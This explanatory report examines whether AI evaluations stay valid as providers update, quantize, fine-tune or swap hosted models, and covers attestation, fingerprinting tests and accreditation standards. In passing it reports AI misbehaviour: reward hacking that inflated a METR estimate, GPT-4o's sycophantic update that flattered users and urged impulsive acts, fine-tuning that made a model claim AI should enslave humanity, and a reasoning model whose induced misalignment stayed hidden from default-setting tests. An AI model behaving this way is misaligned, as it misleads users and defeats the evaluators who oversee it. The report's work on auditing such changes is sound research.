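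Cai and colleagues measured a modest slowdown from the protection when they served a small model, Llama 3 8B, from a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. A test on one chip does not establish how much a frontier model that runs across many chips would slow down, and the engineering may cost more than the lost speed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation at commercial scale needs a key-management system that AI services do not yet have.

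Attestation also requires trust in the hardware manufacturer, and it does not protect customers from a provider that controls the whole attestation system. The software inside the environment has to be open to inspection, or customers learn only that an unknown program is running unchanged. Attestation does not cover components outside the environment, such as a safety filter on another server.

For a third-party sign-off, the evaluator would also need to test an attested system and put its attestation report on record. Many of the pre-release tests described earlier would still not match the product, because the evaluator had switched off filters that customers cannot switch off. If the provider attested the weights separately from the surrounding software, a reader could confirm that the weights were the same and see that the filters differed.

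### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider could use one to prove that it produced an answer using weights with a given hash, or that it ran the model within declared settings. Anyone could then check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Kang and colleagues that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. Researchers have since designed proof systems specifically for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large ones as substantial in 2025. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, and a customer who wanted assurance about every answer would need a separate proof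 for each.

### Statistical tests of whether two endpoints behave alike

Statistical tests, sometimes called behavioural fingerprinting, can work without the provider's help. The tester compares the deployed model's answers with those from a trusted copy of the evaluated model or with earlier answers from the same endpoint.

Comparing individual answers is not enough to identify a model, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues found that answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies of two open models. Asking a model its name is even less useful, because the provider can use the system prompt to tell it to give a different one. A more direct check is possible if the provider shares the random seed behind an answer. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this check from tests that compare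 only the overall pattern of answers.

Gao and colleagues therefore compare distributions of answers. They take two answers to the same prompt and let *k* be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test then measures the distance between the reference and the endpoint:

distance = (average *k* within the reference) + (average *k* within the endpoint) − 2 × (average *k* between them)

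If the deployed model is the one that was evaluated, its answers should resemble the evaluated model's answers as closely as they resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets of answers should be near zero. To judge whether an observed distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and check how often the recalculated distance is at least as large.

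The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a hosting company whose endpoints all passed.

A dishonest host can weaken the test by using the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit Llama model with answers from the original. Once the 8-bit share was down to 20%, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest host.

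A test must also tolerate differences between honest hosts, which may serve the same model with different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two existing tests to do this. One was the test by Gao and colleagues. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where an endpoint's answer ranks among many answers from a local copy of the model. After the adjustment, neither test could detect a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

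The method that Mei and colleagues propose scores how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the advertised model:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gave it), *H*ₜ is the expected surprise at that position, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than an honest host's settings would explain.

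With 200 requests, this method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. For each of the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They based this classification on the hosts' own descriptions and a short probe, so some endpoints could have been dishonest in ways the probe missed. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The method needs the advertised model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model can use it on that model. The evidence for the method comes from a preprint by the company that developed it.

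The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, which is the most relevant result for later versions and successors. When a host advertised Qwen3.8-27B but sent 10% of requests to Qwen3.6-27B, the method detected the substitution in 33% of audits with short answers and 69% with long ones. When the substitute was the developer's own deployment of the older model, the method detected it in at most 7% of audits with long answers, even when a quarter of the requests went to that model.

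Unlike Mei and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tested complete replacement, which is what happens when a provider redirects an alias. In their experiments with 13 models, the test always distinguished two models unless both belonged to the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, in 76% of trials. An audit that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the provider has not switched to a closely related model.

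A difference is also hard to interpret. One endpoint in the study by Mei and colleagues openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that changes to system prompts or sampling settings can lead a tester to wrongly accuse a host of substituting the model. Such a flag may still be useful to a reader of a sign-off, since the system prompt is part of the configuration, but it doesn't identify what changed.

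Evaluators can compare a closed model with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token at a time and track the probabilities that the model assigns to it. They report detecting changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Some providers do not reveal these probabilities, and Anthropic did not in March 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the model's output. They look for prompts where the top next tokens are about equally likely, because a small change in the model is then likely to change which one it picks. For models that act as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test based on which tools the model calls. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in the paper's experiments.

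An evaluator could run one of these tests on the day of an evaluation and repeat it weekly, at little expense, to learn when the endpoint changes. A baseline from a pre-release checkpoint with its filters off would be less helpful, because the product would differ from it on the first day for known reasons.

A determined provider can still defeat such monitoring by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model, or by adjusting a new model until it answers them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and a changing set of private ones. They recommend attestation where the provider has a reason to hide changes, and fingerprinting for routine monitoring. Contracts may also restrict monitoring, since six of the nine companies on the scorecard have terms of service that either limit benchmarking explicitly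 or contain broad clauses about competing products that might cover it.

### Why a matching model does not make the evaluation sound

These methods address only whether users reach the configuration that the evaluator tested, not whether the evaluator measured it properly. For example, reward hacking inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, and cryptographic proof that every customer was using the same model would not have corrected it. Such proof also can't extend a report to risks that the evaluator never examined.

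A failed identity check does not show that the finding is now false. The June filter change, for example, left the 60 in 200 figure intact. The size of a statistical difference is only a rough guide to how much has changed in practice. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had similar scores, often because both mostly failed, in different ways.

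## How much behaviour changes between versions and successors

Once a customer knows that a provider has changed a model since its evaluation, the next question is how much the change could have affected the result. The most direct way to measure this is to repeat an audit exactly. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months on models from five providers.

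### One fairness audit, run three times

Each model acted as a screening tool for a venture capital fund. It received a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious and in the same three countries. This gave 216 founder profiles. Facchini submitted each one 25 times, so one run of each model took 5,400 calls.

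The first round took place on September 14, 2025, the second exactly a year later, and the third on October 18 and 19, 2026. The third round used six pitches from different industries, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. Only one of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name by the second round.

| Model first audited | What became of it | Successor audited in September 2026 | Average extra investment for elite founders, original and successor |
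|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still on offer, with a shutdown set for January 14, 2027 | gpt-5.6-sol | €16,950 and €24,987 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141 and €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gone since May 14, 2026 from the hosting service that Facchini used | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | €31,421 and €75,055 |
| mistral-large-2411 | Retired on May 31, 2026 | mistral-large-2512 | €24,084 and €19,691 |

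Every model favoured founders from elite universities. The preference appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, counting both Septembers and the October repeats. In October, Facchini also tested six models on six pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol.

The size of the preference was much less stable, and in DeepSeek's case its form also changed. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders slightly more often than others and gave them much more money when it did. Its successor favoured them mainly when deciding whether to invest. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, but an auditor who tracked only the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded an improvement, because that gap shrank from €30,435 to €9,403.

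Mistral's result depends on the measure used. In euros, the gap shrank slightly, which could be chance. Facchini's main measure divides the gap by the spread of all the amounts, and on that scale the preference more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the successor's amounts varied much less. Of the four pairs, only DeepSeek's showed a change in the elite preference that remained statistically significant after the strictest correction. Facchini measured three of the successors a year after their predecessors, so those comparisons also include anything else that changed in that year.

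The remaining original, gpt-4.1, is a dated snapshot, yet its preference for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 on the same scale, and its preference for French over White American founders, which was 0.30 in 2025, disappeared. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical. A joint test of the audit's nine effects found a difference that would arise by chance about once in 200 times, but no single effect passed the stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample. The 2025 data also lack a record of which model produced each response, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model or its serving setup.

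The October repeats help check whether such a change could be ordinary variation. gpt-4.1 moved only from 0.37 to 0.38 in five weeks, which suggests that the one-year change was real. But Claude Fable 5.1 moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, under the same name and settings, which is more than gpt-4.1 had moved in a year. Facchini repeated each model only once, so the repeats don't show how much an unchanged model varies between runs. The change in gpt-4.1 is therefore probable but not established.

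A 2025 audit finding that these models favour elite founders would also have been correct for their successors, but its estimate of the size of that preference would have been wrong for most of them.

### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains this pattern with a theory called evidence anchoring, which classifies an audit result by whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and by whether the organisation that answers for the system or an outside party controls changes to the model. If the property belongs to the class and an outside provider controls the model, the property outlasts the evidence for it, which describes only one model.

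Evaluation evidence can become outdated in two ways. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example through new infrastructure, filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model offered under a given name. Google replaced a model this way on October 8, 2026, when it redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash and disclosed the change in a changelog. Facchini also read the contracts of six firms and found that none of the firms promised to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes to it.

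The theory suggests two remedies. Auditors can test a property across many models, so that the evidence applies to the class of models. Or providers can give customers some control back by keeping fixed versions stable, giving notice of changes and naming the exact model in every response. An organisation that runs open weights on its own machines already has this control.

The audit is a fairly weak test of the theory. Facchini needed a property that was large and present in all the models, so its persistence was likely from the start. The result doesn't show how many other properties persist. The hypotheses about persistence and drift took their current form only after the first two rounds. The prediction that a successor will differ on at least one of nine effects is also easy to satisfy. All the data come from one task and from one of the theory's four combinations of property and control.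 The paper is a single-author preprint, and its author used Claude to draft substantial parts of the text and help write the analysis scripts.

Distinguishing claims about a class of models from claims about a single model is still useful. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but Facchini's results give some reason to doubt that a measurement of a hosted model stays accurate for that long.

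### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known earlier comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study led to an argument about what had changed, and some headlines took it to mean that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

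AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version of GPT-4 was working out the answer, since the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite.

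The percentages above come from a revised version of the study that includes 500 composites, so the drop does not depend on using primes alone. However, the critics excluded composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which have a small factor that is easy to find. The March model could have recognised the easy composites and still guessed on the hard ones.

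Much of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 responded when told to reason step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just a yes or no. When the researchers asked both for a bare answer, the gap was much smaller, at 59.6% against 51.0%. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

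The importance of distinguishing behaviour from capability in a sign-off depends on the finding. A finding about product quality can lapse without any loss of capability, because a change in behaviour can break a customer's software. If a later version scores lower on a test of dangerous capabilities using the same prompt, it may only have stopped displaying an ability that another prompt would bring out.

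Later results vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had not changed, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Facchini cites a different study in which GPT-3.5's answers to questions about 18 managerial biases stayed largely consistent between an early and a late version. Kaplan objects that researchers in this area rarely state the smallest change their tests could have detected, and that two runs of an unchanged model can differ.

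### Further training and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that further training can change a model's behaviour substantially without its developer noticing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it proactively. Users noticed that the updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

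The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. The rollout finished on April 25. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the damage, and started a full rollback on April 28.

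An outside evaluator's earlier results on cyber-attack skills, for example, might have applied quite well to the updated model. They would not have helped detect sycophancy, because repeating a test reveals changes only in what it measures. Judging an update one component at a time is also risky, because a reviewer who looked at each training change separately in this case could have approved them all.

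### Narrow fine-tuning

Developers and business customers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. This can change its behaviour well beyond that job. Kaplan cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The effect can be rare. When another researcher, Dickson, repeated the procedure on nine open models, 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning.

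Kaplan's own experiment suggests that a test can miss such a shift. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B became steadily less aligned as the share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning without changing the weights, it too became steadily less aligned as the share rose.

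An evaluator who tested the Qwen model in its default setting could have passed it, and an operator who later turned off reasoning to save money would have exposed the problem. Kaplan deliberately induced the shift in two small models, so the experiment shows that this kind of concealment is possible but not how common it is.

Ordinary specialisation has less predictable effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical versions of open models with the models they came from. The UltraMedical versions were consistently safer, the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe versions were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size.

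The choice of test can even determine whether a fine-tuned model appears more or less safe than the original. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems gave harmful answers less often than the original on one safety benchmark and more often on another. A customer who is told that fine-tuning left a model's safety intact needs to know which benchmark was used.

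### Quantization

Storing weights at lower precision (quantization) usually lowers a model's measured quality only slightly, as with the 8-bit Llama model described earlier. But quality scores don't reliably show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar tested 45 quantized versions in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). In nine of them, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score had risen by more than eight points.

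Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 4-bit copies of three small models. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. By contrast, when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

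Kadadekar had found that two other 4-bit formats cut refusals by Llama 3.2 3B by more than 20 points. He used different prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the model and the number of bits are not enough to predict the effect. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, keeping their size but destroying their pattern, the average effect on refusals was close to zero. He concludes that each compressed version needs its own comparison with the original.

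Kaya also measured how much a minor change to a model affects individual answers. An 8-bit copy gave harmful replies at about the same overall rate, but up to 10% of the replies switched between harmful and harmless. An evaluator who compares a few transcripts from before and after an update will therefore probably find differences even if the update had no overall effect. Comparing rates over many prompts, with a control like the 8-bit copy, avoids mistaking those differences for an effect of the update.

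The models in these two studies had at most about seven billion parameters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the findings on ordinary quantization inconclusive so far and cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently. The falls of 60 points or more may therefore occur only in very small models.

### System prompts, reasoning effort, filters and tools

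Changes outside the weights can also affect a product. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling the model to write less. Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing, according to InfoQ (2026), but broader tests later showed a 3% fall in quality for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

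The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because some users were waiting too long. The change reduced the computation behind each answer, and internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks at the medium setting. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Between those dates, a software fault was also deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions.

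These problems overlapped and affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says that neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the complaints at first. Customers using the API were unaffected. For several weeks, an evaluation of Opus 4.6 through the API would have been accurate for API users but would have overstated the model's quality in Claude Code.

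There is less evidence about safety filters. According to the documents Facchini collected, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with the same weights and a new safety filter. Facchini did not test the model before and after the change, so the example shows only that developers make such changes. As in the Larch case, the effect on an earlier result would depend on whether the evaluator had tested the model with the filter on.

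Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a safety claim based on a product's tool rather than a test of the product. Companies advertised legal research software as free of hallucinations (invented information) on the grounds that it retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Retrieval may have made the software more reliable than a model without it, but its presence did not show how often the whole product made mistakes.

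### What carries over within a model family

A predecessor's results are informative because developers often reuse data and training methods, and sometimes weights, from one model to the next. Facchini attributes the preference for elite founders to training data that reflects past investor behaviour, which a new model is likely to learn from too. Kadadekar also found similar behaviour within a model family. Both sizes of Llama 3.2 refused less often in each of two 4-bit formats, though the smaller model's refusal rate fell by roughly three times as many points.

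An evaluator can use such resemblances to decide what to test first in a successor. Estimating the size of an effect from a related model's results is much riskier. The euro gap in Facchini's audit more than doubled between one pair of models and shrank between two others.

Reynolds argues that findings repeated across related models can look like independent support for a claim when they have a common source. Six of Facchini's 16 positive runs were October repeats, and the rest came from models that probably learned from similar data. Together, the runs are strong evidence that the next language model will share the preference, but they are not 16 separate confirmations. Reynolds recommends testing a regularity on a system from a different lineage to find out how general it is.

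Findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability are the least safe to extend to a successor, because developers build successors to be more capable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete AISI's Zero Energy range, but its successor GPT-6 Astra completed it. Capability can also grow between checkpoints of one model, as the two tests of Mythos Preview suggest. METR's forecast for OpenAI's next models was more defensible because METR gave it a time limit and stated its assumption about the pace of progress.

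A finding that a model has a dangerous capability is safer to extend to later versions and successors. AI as Normal Technology argues that a model gains its capabilities during its long initial training, and that later fine-tuning mostly affects whether it displays them. This argument applies best to updates of the same model. A smaller or cheaper successor might lack the capability, but wrongly assuming it kept the capability would do less harm than wrongly assuming it lost it.

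Findings about tendencies such as refusing requests, flattering users or exceeding instructions are harder to extend in either direction. Developers deliberately adjust these tendencies in late training, and the GPT-4o update shows that they can also shift by accident. GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated attacks but better in OpenAI's tests on ordinary coding work, and no one could have predicted both changes from Sol's results alone.

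## What an evaluator's accreditation covers

Deciding how much of an old finding applies to a changed model takes technical judgement. Customers who can't make that judgement themselves may look for an accredited evaluator. But accreditation is an assessment of the evaluator, so it doesn't extend a result to the model's next version.

### The chain from accreditation body to model

An accreditation body assesses evaluators, and the evaluators assess products or companies. For example, UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, accredited the certification company BSI to certify AI management systems, the procedures by which organisations govern their development and use of AI. UKAS vouches for BSI's competence and impartiality in certifying a client's procedures, and neither organisation certifies an AI model as part of this process.

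Accreditation bodies also need recognition, which they get separately for each activity. ILAC, an international association of accreditation bodies, lists separate recognitions of the Singapore Accreditation Council for testing, inspection and other work. The council kept its recognition under a new international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a laboratory applying for accreditation first defines the tests and methods it wants accredited. The accreditation body then assesses its staff, methods, equipment and management. A laboratory could therefore be accredited to measure bias in hiring software without anyone having assessed whether it can test a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

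Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an evaluator may apply a method properly even though the method cannot support the intended claim. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves. But Kalkar and colleagues say that some criteria for evaluating AI still lack reliable ways to measure them, so accreditation for a test of those criteria would be less reassuring than accreditation for, say, measuring the strength of steel.

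Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has designed an accreditation programme for firms that test generative AI applications, and expected to open it in the third quarter of 2026. *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns customers that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment describes the system as it was when the firm tested it, and "Post-assessment changes and updates are not covered." The 12-month accreditation applies to the firm, and its report on a system could become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model.

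### How to read a scope

The list of activities for which an evaluator is accredited is its accreditation scope, which the accreditation body usually publishes as a schedule to the certificate. SAMM (2026), Malaysia's laboratory accreditation scheme, published a 20-page schedule for a software-testing laboratory in Kuala Lumpur. It includes these two entries, shortened here:

| Product | Type of test | Method |
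|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies, including AI, blockchain, cybersecurity and digital forensics | Static testing of qualities such as functional suitability, reliability and security | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, on requirements engineering |
| The same technologies | Reviews of material from the requirements, design, development, testing and deployment stages | ISO/IEC 20246, on work product reviews |

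Static testing means examining software or its documents without running the software. A customer can infer from these entries that SAMM found the laboratory competent to check an AI product's specifications and design documents by the named methods. The 400 attempts to get attack software out of Larch, the invented model from the first section, would fall outside both entries because the evaluator had to run the model. The entries also list no specific model, so the laboratory's accreditation would stay the same if the developer replaced Larch. The schedule is valid until January 2031. By then, few of the AI products the laboratory reviewed in 2026 are likely to be on sale in the same form.

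A laboratory's name is a poor guide to what its accreditation covers. In June 2026 the Polish research institute NASK announced an accreditation for testing consumer internet-connected devices against a European security standard (*The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation*, 2026). A customer who saw "AI" in the accredited facility's name could easily assume that the accreditation was for testing AI models. Another Polish certificate, Łukasiewicz's *Certyfikat akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025), belongs to the laboratories of an institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. It refers readers to a separate scope document for the accredited activities, so the certificate alone does not show that they include testing AI.

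A fixed scope lists the exact tests and methods that the accreditation body has assessed, and it can specify a method's edition. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), for a Spanish laboratory that tests electrical and automotive parts, lists one standard both without a date and in its 2004 edition. Under a flexible scope, the accreditation body sets boundaries, such as a type of product and a measurement technique, and the laboratory can add or update methods within them without applying for each change. It must validate the new methods and keep a current list of them.

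Flexible scopes suit AI testing because methods go out of date quickly. A laboratory with a fixed scope might be accredited only for a set of jailbreak prompts that every new model already refuses. With a flexible scope it could add new prompts, though customers would have to rely more on the laboratory's own judgement that the updated test works. Both kinds of scope define what the laboratory may test under its accreditation, so a flexible scope does not let it apply Larch's results to Larch 2.

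### What the main standards certify

Accreditation bodies use different standards for different activities. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body, lists ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, 17020 for inspection and 17021-1 for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certification of products, processes and services. A customer who wants to know what happens after an update can first check which standard the evaluator worked under.

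| Standard | Who works under it | What the result is about | What happens when the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The items tested | The report still describes the old item |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A product, process or installation, judged against requirements | The report still describes what the inspector examined |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certification bodies | The products listed on a certificate | The maker reports relevant changes and the certification body decides what to do |
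| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management-system certification bodies | How an organisation runs a process | The certificate usually continues if the organisation still meets the standard |

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a test report to state that its results relate only to the items tested. If a laboratory applied the March results for Larch to the April release under its accreditation, it would be making claims about a release it had not tested.

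Inspection gives the evaluator more room for judgement. An inspector examines a product or installation and decides whether it meets requirements, which can be general enough to need professional judgement. This suits safety reviews of robots or vehicles, where a single measurement is rarely enough to determine whether they are safe.

Only product certification includes a standing procedure for handling changes to the product. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the maker must promptly tell the certification body about changes that may affect whether the product still meets the requirements. The certification body then decides whether to test again, review documents, issue a revised certificate or do nothing. If Larch had held such a certificate, the developer would probably have had to report the June filter change. The procedure depends on the maker recognising that a change matters, and OpenAI failed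 to recognise this about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### One tested sample or continuing surveillance

Product certificates also differ in how much they cover. In the simplest type of scheme described in ISO/IEC 17067, the certification body tests one or more samples and issues a certificate that covers only those samples, not items the maker produces later. Other schemes add surveillance, which can include testing samples from the factory or the market, inspecting production, or auditing the maker's quality management.

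A certificate for one sample of Larch would cover only the March checkpoint, which customers never used. Under a surveillance scheme, the certification body could have bought access to Larch as a customer and repeated some of the tests every month. It would then have had a good chance of noticing in September or October that the name "larch" led to a different model.

Surveillance is harder for hosted AI than for factory goods. A kettle bought from a shop will not change on the way to the laboratory, but a provider can change a hosted model between two requests and might recognise the certification body's test prompts. Monthly checks could miss a harmful update that lasted four days, as the GPT-4o update did. The scheme would therefore need providers to report changes promptly, as well as periodic tests.

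Accreditation bodies also carry out surveillance, but of evaluators. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) includes routine surveillance and renewal assessments of accredited laboratories. That an evaluator is "subject to surveillance" does not mean anyone is still checking the models it tested.

### AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), it sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, maintains and continually improves such a system. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system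 certification, so an accreditation body checks a certifier's competence in AI as well as in auditing generally.

Suppose Larch's developer obtains a 42001 certificate in January for "the development and provision of language models". The auditors have checked that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and records its decisions. By September the company has changed Larch's weights and filter and then replaced the model. The certificate remains valid because the company still develops and provides language models under the same procedures.

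The certificate is still relevant to updates. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. Auditors could ask for the assessment of Larch 2 at the next surveillance audit, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires at least once a year. If the developer had released the model without one, the auditors could record a failure to meet the standard and require a correction. If the developer had assessed the risk carefully and decided to accept a high one, the auditors might find nothing wrong.

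A customer can infer that the developer probably has a process for reviewing model changes, and that an outsider has checked examples of it. The developer still decides which changes are significant. The auditors also work from samples, so they may never look at the file for the model a particular customer uses. Customers could easily mistake the certification mark for a sign that a product conforms, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits companies from using the mark in ways that suggest this.

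### NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory

In June 2026, ANAB, an American accreditation body, announced that it had accredited the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020 (ANAB, 2026). It was ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of "physical AI", meaning robots, autonomous vehicles and similar machines. NVIDIA Halos combines safety hardware, software and inspection services, and the laboratory inspects systems that other companies build with it.

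A company that buys a robot from one of those builders can infer that ANAB found the laboratory competent, consistent and impartial enough to inspect such systems, but not that its own robot was inspected or passed. To establish that, it needs an inspection report that lists the robot's hardware and software versions and the requirements the inspectors applied. If the maker has since replaced the model that controls the robot's movements, the buyer also needs an argument that the report still applies. ANAB describes the inspections as a foundation for future certification, so even a favourable report is not a product certificate.

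The laboratory belongs to NVIDIA, which supplies Halos. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows this by recognising inspection bodies with different degrees of independence, including bodies within companies that design or supply the items they inspect. ANAB's announcement uses "independent verification" to describe ANAB's check of the laboratory, not the laboratory's relationship to NVIDIA. The announcement does not state which degree of independence the laboratory has, and a buyer would have good reason to ask.

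### California's two laws on AI auditors

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that give AI auditors official status in California. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law gives official approval to the models themselves.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the application requirements and designation criteria, which must take account of the applicant's technical staff, methods and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

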